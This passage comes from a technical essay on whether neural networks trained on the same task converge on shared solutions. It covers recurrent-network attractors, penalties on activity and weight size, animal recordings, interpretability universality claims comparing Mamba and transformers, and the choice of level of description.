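The penalty covers only linear prediction, so a network might in principle have kept the old solution in a form that linear prediction would miss. The fixed points are evidence against this. On the integration task, for example, the penalised network had no line of slow points to hold the running total. Its unstable fixed points had oscillating directions, and it did not appear to use them directly for storage. A linear readout also identified the context much less reliably than in a standard network, although a nonlinear readout could still identify it.

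The penalised networks usually performed a little worse under training conditions, and their flip-flop outputs had small but visible errors. The attractor solution may achieve a lower error, in which case ordinary training finds it because it is better at the task, and the task is partly responsible for the agreement. Alternatively, both kinds of solution could perform about equally well, but the penalty interferes with training. The penalised networks' better results in strong noise show that their solutions are not just poor copies of the attractor solution. These results don't tell us which explanation is right, though, because the networks were not trained for those conditions. Whether the alternatives count as solving the task also depends on how much error we accept.

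### What small weights and low activity favour

To separate the preferences of training from differences in error, we need a task on which many solutions are exactly equally good. Qian and Pehlevan, who also ran the penalty experiments, later analysed such a case. Their linear network runs in continuous time:

dx/dt = −x + Wx + b u(t)

y = cᵀx

The network receives a pulse of size z and must output z after a delay τ. Its output at any other time doesn't matter. Since the network is linear, it solves the task perfectly whenever

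cᵀ exp((W − I)τ) b = 1

This is one equation for all the weights together, so it leaves an enormous family of perfect solutions. To see which ones different pressures favour, they fixed the length of c at 1 and minimised a combined cost:

average of ∫ ‖x(t)‖² dt + λ (‖W‖² + ‖b‖²)

The first part is the total activity over time and the second is the size of the weights. When λ is very large, only the weights matter, and the best solution is W = α c cᵀ, where α is below 1. This matrix has a single active direction, along which the state decays slowly. For delays of 1 or more, the optimal α approaches 1, so the state hardly decays and the solution is close to a line attractor.

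When λ is close to zero, only activity matters. The total activity can't be less than τ/N, where N is the number of units, and a chain comes within a constant factor of this limit:

W = (1 − a) I + k Γ, with a = N/τ

Γ passes each unit's activity to the next, and k is a gain much larger than a. The stimulus enters as a tiny signal and grows as it moves along the chain. It reaches the readout at about time τ and then decays, so the network is almost inactive for most of the delay. The total activity is about πτ/N.

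For a delay of 10 and a chain of 100 units, the formulas give an α of 0.95 for the single direction, which is the value that minimises activity.

| | One slow direction | Chain of 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| Total activity | About 27 | About 0.3 |
| Squared size of W | 0.9 | More than 18,000 |
| Sensitivity to noise | 10 | At least 318 |

The last row measures how much noise inside the network reaches the output. Let q(s) be the vector that says how strongly a small disturbance to each unit affects the output a time s later, and let x(t) be the response to a pulse of size 1. The product q(τ − t) · x(t) equals 1 at every moment of the delay, because the current state has to produce an output of 1 at time τ. If the activity x is small, q must therefore be large. Integrating over the delay gives

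E_x E_q ≥ τ²

where E_x is the total activity and E_q is the total squared length of q, the noise sensitivity in the table. A network can save activity only by becoming more sensitive to noise.

Between the two extremes, the best chain length is proportional to λ^(−1/4) τ^(3/4), so making λ 10,000 times smaller makes the chain about ten times longer. A chain of several units can therefore be the best way to remember a single number if activity is penalized heavily enough.

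Qian and Pehlevan show that ordinary training, by gradient descent from small initial weights, lines up W, b and c along one direction, even though this arrangement gives no lower error than a chain. Here, training produces agreement that the task does not require.

But gradient descent does not quite produce a memory. If the delay is longer than 2, it overshoots α = 1 unless something keeps the network stable. With a delay of 10, it settles at about 1.15. The output then starts at 0.23 of the stimulus, grows to match it at time 10, and is 4.4 times too large at time 20. Their proof reaches the persistent solution only by capping the weight at 1. A task with variable delays would also rule out the growing solution, because that solution is correct at only one moment. The simplest solution is then a state that persists. In this example, training produces the preference for one direction, and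 the task makes the state persist.

The same trade-off appeared in the tanh networks, which lost their stable fixed points and became more sensitive to noise under a strong penalty on activity. The exact relation between activity and noise no longer holds in these networks.

### Comparisons with animals

Animals learn by different rules and under different constraints than trained networks, so they can help test whether the common solution comes from the task. Pagan and colleagues provide the most direct test, using rats that judged sound pulses by location or by pitch. They describe any line-attractor solution with two vectors. The input vector i is the direction in which a pulse pushes the state, and the selection vector s determines how much of that push remains after the state relaxes back onto the line. The lasting effect of the pulse is s · i.

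To solve the task, s · i must be larger when a feature is relevant than when it is irrelevant. Pagan and colleagues split the difference into three parts:

Δ(s · i) = s̄ · Δi_⊥ + s̄ · Δi_∥ + Δs · ī

A bar marks an average over the two contexts and Δ marks the difference between them. The symbols ∥ and ⊥ mark the parts of the change in input that lie along the line attractor and at right angles to it. For example, let the line run along the first of two axes, and let s be (1, 1). The network can ignore an irrelevant pulse in three ways:

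- It can change a push along the line from (1, 0) to (0, 0).
- It can change a push off the line from (0, 1) to (0, 0).
- It can leave the push at (0, 1) and change s from (1, 1) to (1, 0).

In each case, a pulse's lasting effect is 1 when the pulse is relevant and 0 when it is not. The trained networks clustered in the corner for the third solution, where the context changes s, but networks built by hand worked with any mixture of the three.

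The rats did not share this preference. Recordings from seven rats showed that the effect of context on a pulse appeared immediately in some and built up gradually in others. The speed sometimes differed between location and pitch in the same animal. Speed distinguishes the first way of ignoring a pulse from the other two, so the recordings show that the rats differed but not exactly where each rat falls within the range. The variation also predicted behaviour, so it was not just measurement noise. If context takes time to act, pulses shortly before the decision should show less of its effect than earlier ones. The neural and behavioural measures had a correlation of −0.73, with the negative sign the theory predicts, although they came from different halves of the stimulus.

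The analysis assumes a line attractor, so we can't use it to determine whether the rats needed one. The trajectories were nearly straight while the rats accumulated evidence, which is consistent with the assumption.

Qian and Pehlevan compared their solutions with recordings from the anterior lateral motor cortex of mice, a region involved in preparing movements. The mice had to remember a left or right cue until a go cue prompted them to respond. The researchers trained networks to reproduce one averaged signal from the recordings, up to just after the go cue, while varying λ and the amount of noise. They then tested the networks on the period not used in training. When small weights dominated, the output stayed high after the response instead of decaying, and when low activity dominated, it decayed too quickly. Networks with intermediate values predicted the recordings best.

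Networks with relatively low activity also reproduced the recordings in another way, since activity patterns that account for little of the variance could strongly influence the choice. Training with the usual preference for small weights thus seems to leave out something about this part of the brain. But the evidence comes from one region and one task, and the networks match only a one-dimensional signal and some qualitative effects of disturbances, so other combinations of training penalties might match the data equally well.

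### How far each explanation goes

For the three tasks in the penalty experiments, training probably accounts for most of the agreement on attractors. Changing the objective removed the attractors, but the networks still did the tasks reasonably well, which suggests that the tasks do not require them. The networks Pagan and colleagues engineered lead to the same conclusion for context-dependent decisions, at a finer level of detail.

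A preference for simple solutions cannot fully explain the agreement, though, because networks trained in the usual way found several types of solution on the timing tasks of Turner and colleagues. The preference produces agreement only if one solution is clearly the simplest. In the flip-flop task, the obvious candidate for the simplest is a resting state for each combination of bits. To reproduce an interval, a network's state can circle in a loop or move along a single path, and neither is obviously simpler. The task therefore determines how many simple solutions there are, and training keeps networks close to them. Harder tasks may narrow the choice, as the contravariance principle suggests.

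Architecture can change which solution is simplest. Gates near 1 create many slow directions without precise weights, so the pressure towards small weights would favour a single slow direction in a vanilla network but do little to remove the extra ones in a GRU. This would fit the 2019 finding that gated integrators spread their inputs over more modes, but neither the penalty experiments nor the efficiency analysis included gated networks.

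One way to test the explanations against each other would be to apply the similarity penalty to vanilla networks, GRUs and LSTMs on a task that becomes gradually harder. If the task forces the shared solution, then beyond some level of difficulty no architecture should be able to succeed without it. Qian and Pehlevan raise the same possibility for networks that learn many tasks at once, where the extra demands might rule out alternatives.

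## What do the results imply for universality claims in interpretability?

Recurrent networks agree to different degrees depending on the task, the training objective and the property being compared. Interpretability researchers mostly study image classifiers and language models, and they make a similar claim about those networks, usually with fewer conditions.

### The hypothesis in its strong and weak forms

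In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed universality as the third of three claims about trained networks: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A feature is something a network detects, such as a curve at a particular angle, and represents with a single unit or a weighted combination of units. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them.

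Olah and colleagues drew their evidence from image classifiers. Curve detectors and detectors for places where fine detail borders coarse detail appeared in four architectures (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). Olah and colleagues called this evidence "anecdotal" and warned that a detector for fur and a detector for dog bodies could correlate strongly and still be different features. To establish universality, researchers would have to find the same features in many models and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them.

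In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah went further and described networks with different architectures and training data as "literally learning the same weights".

Olah and colleagues did not think that research on circuits would collapse if the universality hypothesis turned out to be false. Researchers would then concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. If the hypothesis were true in the strongest sense, they could compile something like a periodic table of features. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) overstates the case when it claims that efforts to understand large language models would be "practically doomed to failure" without universality. We could still study one model without knowing whether others resemble it, but we would have to do more work, because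 each new model would need its own explanation.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish strong and weak forms of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality means that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality means that the models share underlying principles, but each implements them with its own, somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

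### One algorithm, many circuits

Chughtai and colleagues tested both forms on group composition. A group is a set of operations, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects, in which doing one operation after another always has the same effect as a single operation from the set. The network receives two operations, a and b, and must name the operation ab that combines them. The researchers found that their networks do this in three steps.

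1. Turn a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply the matrices, which gives ρ(ab).
3. Score every candidate answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), the sum of that matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when c = ab.

The map ρ from operations to matrices is called a representation, and most groups have several. For example, in addition on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2, one network could represent the hour n as a rotation by 30n degrees. The score of a candidate answer is twice the cosine of the angle between its rotation and that of the right answer, which gives 2 for the right answer and 1.73 for its neighbours, 1 and 3. Another network could use rotations by 150n degrees. The right answer still scores 2, but the next-highest scores are now for 7 and 9. A third network could add the two sets of scores, which gives 4 for the right answer and at most 2 for any other. All three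 follow the same algorithm with different features.

The researchers trained one-hidden-layer networks and transformers on seven groups with four random seeds each, 56 networks in all. Every network used the algorithm. For each group and architecture, the learned representations accounted for at least 93% of the variance in the weights that encode inputs and outputs. In one network they analysed in detail, removing the algorithm's predicted contribution from the output made the network perform worse than random guessing, while removing everything else improved its performance.

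Strong universality failed on the same tasks. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 more networks on the reorderings of five objects, changing only the random seed. The group of these reorderings has six representations apart from the trivial one. Networks most often learned two of the six, but some learned more, and which ones they learned varied between seeds. No network learned the six-dimensional representation. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than the simpler networks, although they had more parameters.

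This resembles the pattern in recurrent networks, where Turner and colleagues found a handful of common solution types in varying proportions on timing tasks. The group task has the advantage that mathematicians can list all the representations in advance, so there are at most 63 combinations to look for in a new network. Nobody has such a list for the ways a GRU could reproduce a time interval.

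Even on a simple task, researchers can disagree about whether they have found a counterexample to universality. Zhong and colleagues (2023) reported that networks with different architectures learned different circuits for addition on a clock. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) derives equations for the surfaces on which the networks' activity lies, and concludes that all the architectures studied use the same class of surfaces. Both results can be correct, because networks with different circuits can still have activity of the same shape.

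### Transformers and Mamba

Most large language models are transformers. The best-known recurrent alternative is Mamba, in which each layer carries a state from token to token (tokens are the word fragments that language models read). Its update has the form

h_t = a · h_{t-1} + b

where a and b depend on the most recent tokens, so a works much like the forget gate of an LSTM. Before this step, a short convolution mixes each token with the three before it.

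*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared a 130-million-parameter Mamba model with Pythia-160M, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text with the same tokens. Individual units in the two models were almost uncorrelated, so the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on every layer. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, here with 24,576 entries per layer. The researchers then ran both models on a million tokens and, for each Pythia feature, looked for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly. Two further comparisons show how much of the mismatch between features is unrelated to architecture.

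| Pythia's features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A second autoencoder trained on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| A Pythia model trained from another random seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture lowered the average by only 0.02, less than changing the seed did. Matching features also tended to appear at the same relative depth in both models. The researchers reached the same conclusion with RWKV, another recurrent language model.

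The small gap may overstate how similar Mamba is to Pythia. Mamba has twice as many layers, so each Pythia feature had about 590,000 candidate matches in Mamba but only 295,000 in the second Pythia model, and a larger pool makes a high best correlation more likely. The strongest matches were also mostly features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark, which two models that read the same tokens would almost certainly share. Features with a more complex theme mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, even when the theme seemed to be the same.

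Wang and colleagues also examined induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting B after reading A B … A. In a transformer, one attention head passes information about each token to the next position, and a later head uses this to find what followed A last time. In Mamba, the convolution in one layer merges A and B and writes them into the state one position after B. They consider this the same algorithm as the transformer's with an "off-by-one" difference, although they did not measure the similarity.

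Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, studied a purer form of the task with seven architectures. The model reads 32 key-value pairs, then one of the keys again, and must give that key's value. After "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", for example, the answer is 3. To find out where a trained two-layer model stores the pair, the researchers replaced the relevant key in the list with a wrong one, which makes the model answer incorrectly. They then restored the original activity at a single position in the input to the second layer and checked whether the correct answer returned. The table gives the probability of the correct answer for models with 256 dimensions.

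| Architecture | Intact | Wrong key | Activity restored at the value | Activity restored at the final key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Based (convolution and simplified attention) | 99% | 7% | 99% | 7% |
| Mamba | 90% | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| DeltaNet (a recurrent form of attention) | 85% | 1% | 1% | 85% |

The transformer and Based attached each key to its value and looked it up later. In Mamba and DeltaNet, restoring the activity at the value had no effect, and the first layer had already delivered the answer to the final key. Accuracy alone would suggest that Mamba uses the same method slightly less well.

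Arora and colleagues then looked inside Mamba's first layer. In nine of the ten models that had learned the task reasonably well, the convolution moved information about the key to the position of the next key, and the recurrent state then retrieved it. Because this mechanism also has one step that associates and one that retrieves, they revised their verdict and concluded that Mamba does perform induction, using a different definition of induction from the one they had first applied.

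Mamba could not learn this task without its convolution. On a second task, where a key and its value need not be adjacent, Mamba without convolution assigned 93% probability to the right answer and stored the association at the value, as a transformer does. Removing one component and modestly changing the task was therefore enough to change the mechanism Mamba learned.

### What models agree on

Newer comparisons mostly find that models represent the same things but differ in where and how they compute them. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared two models of computer code on two programming languages. Which concepts had their own circuits depended on the task and carried over between models, but the layers that processed them and the way the circuits built up did not. With only two models, we cannot tell whether architecture, training data or something else caused the difference.

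Even two transformers can differ a good deal in how many attention heads a circuit occupies. According to *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026), models in which groups of heads share part of their computation concentrate a circuit in one or two heads on all three tasks tested, while models with ordinary attention spread it across tens to hundreds. A universality test that expects the same number of heads would therefore count the two variants as different.

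In *Refit the Probe* (2026), four-layer Mamba and LSTM models tracked whether the number of ones in a sequence was odd or even. A linear readout recovered the answer almost perfectly from the last layer of both models. One layer earlier, its score was 0.45 for Mamba and 0.20 for the LSTM. Mamba's last layer also learned the answer abruptly during training, while a transformer improved gradually.

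Universality can only hold among networks that learn the task, and which networks do so depends on their architecture and size. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) compared four architectures. The LSTM recalled stored items 0.5% of the time, no better than chance, and Mamba beat the transformer at tracking a hidden process but lost to it at recall. In *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026), both a transformer and Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba, could do the task, but the smallest transformer that scored above 0.8 needed 5.2 times as much memory.

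Comparisons of overall geometry between language models still have the problems they had in 2019. Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis (2024) holds that models converge on a shared statistical picture of the world as they grow. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), architectural family predicted the CKA similarity of models' middle layers better than developer or training data did, but a nearest-neighbour measure was inconclusive. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses the objection that part of the apparent convergence may come from chance correlations, which become more numerous as the space of possible correlations expands. Untrained networks would be a useful control here too.

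*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes defining two features as the same if some rotation of one model's activity maps one onto the other. This is testable, because tools that work on activity should then transfer between models after the rotation, while tools that work on individual weights should transfer less well. The paper's evidence comes from transformers, from a two-layer model up to Pythia-70m, so it does not show that a rotation would be enough to match a transformer with a recurrent model.

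### How the 2019 finding grew in the retelling

Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) write in their abstract that the fixed points and the routes between them "often" appear universal across architectures, and in their discussion they mention only "hints of universality". Their introduction also leaves room for several universality classes, an idea from physics, where materials as different as water and magnets behave identically near certain transitions because they belong to the same class. Networks in one class would share a property that differs between classes. Vanilla integrators with one slow mode and gated integrators with many could be two such classes.

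Later summaries have dropped most of these qualifications. In their review of earlier work, Torre and colleagues write that "across many tasks" the topology does not depend on the details of the network. The original study used three tasks, and on one of them the fixed-point graphs clustered by activation function.

*The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey by Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), contains the strongest version of the universality claim. It cites the 2019 study for the statement that networks trained on the same task "converge to dynamically equivalent solutions". This omits the study's qualifiers "often" and "appears" and its restriction to three tasks. "Dynamically equivalent" also suggests topological conjugacy, which the study did not test. A reader of the survey alone would expect any two networks that learn to reproduce a time interval to work in the same way, but Turner and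 colleagues' networks fell into at least four types.

Al Mubasher and Awad use the result to justify treating recurrent networks as dynamical systems, but they do not need it. A recurrent network is a dynamical system because it has a state and an update rule, whether or not other networks resemble it.

### What a testable claim has to name

A claim that others can check needs at least six pieces of information. The last column of the table gives them for the 3-bit flip-flop result, the best supported of the three.

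| What to name | Why it matters | The 2019 flip-flop result |
|---|---|---|
| Architectures | Two kinds of attention spread the same circuit over very different numbers of heads | Vanilla, UGRNN, GRU and LSTM, with 64 to 256 units and tanh or rectifier |
| Tasks | Mamba without convolution learned one recall task and failed another | Three bits, trials of 100 steps |
| Training procedure | A penalty on resemblance removed the usual attractors | Gradient descent with momentum, 20,000 updates, a penalty on large weights |
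| Feature compared | Mamba's recall is induction under one definition and not under another | The number of fixed points and the probabilities of moving between them |
| Tolerance | A map without clusters does not show how close the networks are | Missing for the probabilities |
| Share excluded | The excluded networks may be the exceptions | Under 10%, without a breakdown by design |

The claim then becomes that more than nine in ten networks of these designs, trained this way on this task, have the same number of fixed points. This is less exciting than "universal", but anyone could refute it by training another set of networks.

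The number of networks also matters. If n independent networks all agree, the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence. This bound is 53% for four seeds, so a solution found in all four could be absent from half of all networks. It is about 10% for 30 seeds and about 5% for the 56 networks of Chughtai and colleagues, taken together.

### Should we expect solutions to transfer?

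One reason to expect findings to transfer between architectures is that some tasks leave little choice about what a network must track. Any model that recalls a value from a list has to link the value to its key at some point, and the transformers and recurrent models that succeeded all did so. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) explains how recurrent networks learn to track whether a running count is odd or even. The explanation assumes only that the update rule and the readout are smooth and flexible, so it should apply to any architecture with these properties. The paper reports similar results on randomly generated tasks, but describes the application to transformers as less certain.

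Yamins and Nayebi also expect their theorem about hard tasks to extend to recurrent networks. The theorem guarantees little for networks with many more units than they need, but they point out that a model can have many spare parameters and still use most of the directions in a given layer. If large language models do this, they may be closer to the theorem's conditions than laboratory networks are, and we could expect more agreement among them.

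However, an architecture can rule out a solution. GRUs cannot count like an LSTM because their state is bounded, and Mamba cannot store three bits in eight attractors, as the networks in the 2019 study did, because it has only one attractor for each constant input. When the input is constant, a and b in a Mamba layer's update, h ← ah + b, settle to constant values, with a between 0 and 1. The state then has exactly one fixed point, b / (1 − a), and it is stable. Higher layers send nothing back to lower ones, so once the first layer settles, the second receives constant input and settles too, and so on up the model.

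Mamba could still do the flip-flop task. Between pulses, a layer could set a to 0.9999 and b to almost zero, which would preserve 99% of a stored value over 100 steps. Every state would then be a slow point, and a pulse would temporarily lower a so that a new value could replace the old one. So the clearest case of shared topology in the 2019 study would not extend to Mamba, one of today's best-known recurrent architectures, even if Mamba solved the task perfectly.

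Practical uses of interpretability often require models to share more than an algorithm. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an intervention that steers one model may fail in another, and a mechanism researchers identify may be only one of several that produce the same behaviour. If two models represent the same concept in different layers, switching off the component that mattered in the first may have no effect on the second.

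One small network with a different solution disproves a claim about all networks, but agreement among small networks trained on laboratory tasks is weak evidence about large ones. A laboratory network can devote all its units to one task, while a language model uses the same units for thousands of tasks. The simplest solution to a task in isolation may therefore not be the simplest when the task has to share units with others. The networks also differ greatly in size. Arora and colleagues used two-layer models, and the models that Wang and colleagues compared are tiny by current standards.

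Researchers can still use small models to learn what to look for. Induction recurs in many transformer language models, and knowing how it works there gave Wang and colleagues a specific mechanism to test for in Mamba. A 2026 review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, notes that some circuits are universal but many are specific to a model or task. Under weak universality, an explanation of one model is a good first guess about the next, but researchers have to check it by intervening in the new model.

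## At which level should a trained network be described?

Anyone who claims that networks share a solution has to specify which feature they are comparing. The features discussed in earlier sections belong to five levels of description, and the choice of level affects whether two networks count as alike and what we can predict about them.

| Level | What we can predict from it | What it leaves out |
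|---|---|---|
| Weights | Everything the network does, including after damage, if we simulate it | Which of the details matter |
| Geometry of activity | Which inputs lead to similar states, and what a linear readout could recover | How states change over time, and whether the network uses what a readout could recover |
| Linearised dynamics | How fast a small disturbance near a fixed point shrinks, grows or rotates | Large disturbances and the routes between distant fixed points |
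| Fixed-point topology | What the network retains over an unlimited delay, and where a state goes after leaving an unstable point | Speeds, distances and the response to changing inputs |
| Algorithm or input-output behaviour | The outputs, wherever the algorithm holds | The mechanism, and so the effect of damage |

Given the architecture, the weights determine every other level of description, but those other levels don't form a strict hierarchy. Geometry does not determine the eigenvalues, and topology does not determine behaviour. For example, the one-bit network whose input weight fell from 3 to 1 kept its fixed points but could no longer update its memory.

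Knowing a network's weights is also not enough to understand them. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops a theory of when a network implements an algorithm, discusses a network that had to judge whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Inspecting the trained weights gave no indication of whether the network did this. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reports that rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer was enough to reveal the algorithm.

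### Four ways to store one bit

Suppose a vanilla network has four units, and all of them receive the same pulses x. In the shared network, every unit depends on all four:

h_i ← tanh(0.5 (h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄) + 3x)

In the copying network, every unit depends only on unit 1:

h_i ← tanh(2h₁ + 3x)

If all the units start at zero, they stay equal, and each unit in both networks follows the one-bit rule tanh(2h + 3x). The two networks therefore pass through the same states for every sequence of pulses. They also have the same three fixed points, with all units at 0.96, 0 or −0.96, and the same eigenvalues at each point. Albertini and Sontag's theorem normally rules out two such different sets of weights for the same function, but it applies only when no two units have the same input weights.

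Each network also has a version with an update gate, which makes four networks in total. The gate stays at 0.9 between pulses and drops almost to 0 when a pulse arrives. Positive and negative pulses need separate input lines, because on a single line they would push the gate in opposite directions.

| Test | Shared, vanilla | Copying, vanilla | Shared, gated | Copying, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
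| Long delay without pulses | Keeps the bit | Keeps the bit | Keeps the bit | Keeps the bit |
| Small displacement of all units, after ten steps | Practically gone | Practically gone | 42% left | 42% left |
| 0.04 subtracted from every unit at every step | Keeps the bit | Keeps the bit | Loses the bit | Loses the bit |
| Unit 1 held at zero | Keeps the bit | Loses it at once | Keeps the bit | Loses it gradually |

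Topology is enough to predict the first row, because all four networks have two attractors separated by a saddle. Predicting the second row requires the eigenvalues, which the gates move close to 1.

The slower recovery makes the gated networks' memory more vulnerable to a steady push. In the vanilla networks, the pull towards the upper memory is at most 0.27 per step, so a steady push of 0.04 only moves the memory from 0.96 to 0.91. The gate reduces the pull to a tenth, at most 0.027, so the same push drives the state across the border to about −1.4. Estimated from the eigenvalues alone, the displacement would be about 12 times the push in the gated networks and 1.2 times in the vanilla ones. These estimates indicate the greater vulnerability, but the largest push a memory can withstand depends on the full nonlinear rule.

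Neither the topology nor the eigenvalues predict the last row. When unit 1 of the shared network is held at zero, the other three units follow tanh(1.5h) and still have memories at ±0.86. In the copying network, the other three have nothing left to copy. With gates, their values take ten steps to fade to 35%, so a short test might miss the damage. For these vanilla networks, the full Jacobian at the zero state equals the weight matrix, so it would predict the result, but comparing only the eigenvalues discards that information.

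### Marr's levels and what counts as a solution

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can explain a system that processes information. The computational level describes which problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level describes its physical parts. Marr's example was bird flight, which we cannot understand by studying feathers without aerodynamics. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) applies this distinction to neural networks and argues that if a network approximates a symbolic system, such as a formal language, identifying that system helps explain the network's behaviour, even if the network doesn't use symbols internally.

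In Marr's scheme, a recurrent network's input-output behaviour belongs to the computational level, and its weights stand in for the physical implementation. Geometry, linearised dynamics and topology lie between the two, and the scheme does not determine which of the three to call the algorithm.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, treats each level of description as a coarse-graining of the one below. Temperature and pressure, for example, group together a huge number of arrangements of gas molecules. An algorithm similarly groups together all the implementations that carry it out. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. It is a reason to prefer the coarser level, because if many implementations share an algorithm, the algorithm explains their common behaviour.

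The four one-bit networks only partly support this argument. They share a topology, which explains why they all keep the bit during a long delay. But they also differ in ways that affect their behaviour when we perturb the state or remove a unit.

Whether two networks implement the same algorithm also depends on how we define the algorithm. *Exploring weight initialization, diversity of solutions, and degradation in recurrent neural networks* (2019) trained networks on the logical operation AND, where the output should be high only if both inputs were high. One network settled into stable fixed points, while another used a fixed point for the high output and a limit cycle for the low one. If the algorithm is just "apply AND and hold the answer", the two networks share it, but if it includes how they hold the answer, they do not. The related study *Different eigenvalue distributions encode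 the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks* (2020) also found different dynamics among networks trained on the same task, whether that task was AND, OR, XOR or the flip-flop.

Turner and colleagues discuss what counts as a solution before they compare any networks, and draw an analogy with Aristotle's four causes. A network has an architecture (its material), an algorithm or dynamics (its form), a training process that produced it, and a task it serves.

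By their working definition, based on activity and responses to stimuli, the shared and copying vanilla networks are one solution, because no stimulus can distinguish them. This definition is reasonable if we can only record activity and present stimuli, but neuroscientists can also silence parts of a brain. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that did this in the anterior lateral motor cortex of mice. When researchers briefly silenced one hemisphere, the activity that prepares a movement recovered quickly, but when they silenced both, it did not recover before the delay ended. The hemispheres therefore seem to hold the plan partly redundantly and to restore it in each other, rather like the units of the shared network. Recordings without silencing would not easily have shown this. If we are interested in how a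 memory survives damage, the definition of a solution should include responses to damage.

### The same function with different representations

The copying network shows that identical activity can hide different weights. Braun and colleagues show how networks with identical outputs can have very different activity. Their two-layer linear network computes W₂W₁x, so a table X with one input per column gives the hidden states H = W₁X. For any invertible matrix Q,

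(W₂ Q⁻¹)(Q W₁) = W₂ W₁

Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ therefore leaves every output unchanged but turns the hidden states into QH. CKA starts from the pairwise similarities of the hidden states, which are the entries of HᵀH. This matrix becomes

Hᵀ Qᵀ Q H

The similarities stay the same if Q is a rotation or reflection, because QᵀQ is then the identity matrix. Otherwise they can change. Suppose two inputs have the hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose similarity is 0, and the readout passes them on unchanged. If Q has the rows (1, 0.8) and (0, 0.6), the second hidden state becomes (0.8, 0.6) and the similarity rises to 0.8. A readout with the rows (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67) turns the two states back into (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the outputs stay the same.

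Input directions that don't matter for the task add further freedom, because the hidden layer can also carry them as long as the readout ignores or cancels them. Braun and colleagues worked out the complete set of weights that fit the training data and found that it allows almost any similarities between hidden states. They also found that the training data determine these similarities completely if the total squared size of the weights, or of the hidden states and the readout weights, must be as small as possible.

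This affects what we can infer about function from a similarity score. In simulations, Braun and colleagues moved networks at random through the set of perfect solutions. Similarity scores for the unconstrained networks fluctuated unpredictably, even between networks that computed the same function. How well linear regression predicted one network's hidden states from another's depended mostly on each network's type of solution, and only slightly on whether the two computed the same function.

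Trained networks often have hidden states that reflect the task. According to their analysis, robustness to noise in the weights requires this, while good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the input do not. In the example above, the new readout amplifies errors in the hidden layer more than the original does because its squared size is 5.56 rather than 2. With small, equally strong noise on all weights, the average squared error of the network with similarity 0.8 is about 1.9 times that of the original.

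The hidden states of a nonlinear network can also change without changing its predictions. Braun and colleagues trained a network of 1,024 rectifier units to classify handwritten digits, then changed its weights until the hidden states for 1,024 images together resembled a picture of two elephants. The predicted class of every training image stayed the same. They also rearranged or expanded hidden layers in ways that exactly preserve the function the network computes, for example by adding units with no outgoing weights. Test error did not change, but most of the altered networks were more sensitive to noise in the weights.

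In a linear recurrent network, the same trick changes the recurrent weights from W to QWQ⁻¹. This alters the geometry but leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, so such a network can have almost any geometry with the same linear dynamics. This offers a simple explanation for why Maheswaranathan and colleagues found more variation in geometry than in dynamics. It is only partial because tanh and rectifier units act on each coordinate separately, so they do not allow arbitrary changes of coordinates. Braun and colleagues' account of noise applies less well to recurrent networks. In their feedforward networks, small weights, low activity and robustness largely go together, whereas Qian and Pehlevan found that these goals conflict in recurrent networks that store a memory. Favoring robustness may therefore give recurrent networks a different geometry than favoring low activity.

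### How to choose

One sensible rule is to use the coarsest description that still predicts the behaviour we care about. A coarser description covers more networks and usually requires fewer measurements. The topology of a network's dynamics is enough to tell whether it can hold a bit indefinitely. To predict how much interference it tolerates, we also need the speed of those dynamics, and to predict which units it can lose, we need the weights.

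Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition into parts. In biology, for example, a neuron's firing can be treated as a simple step in one mechanism, but it also has its own mechanism, the opening and closing of ion channels. Williams and colleagues would judge a description by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and different purposes can favour different descriptions.

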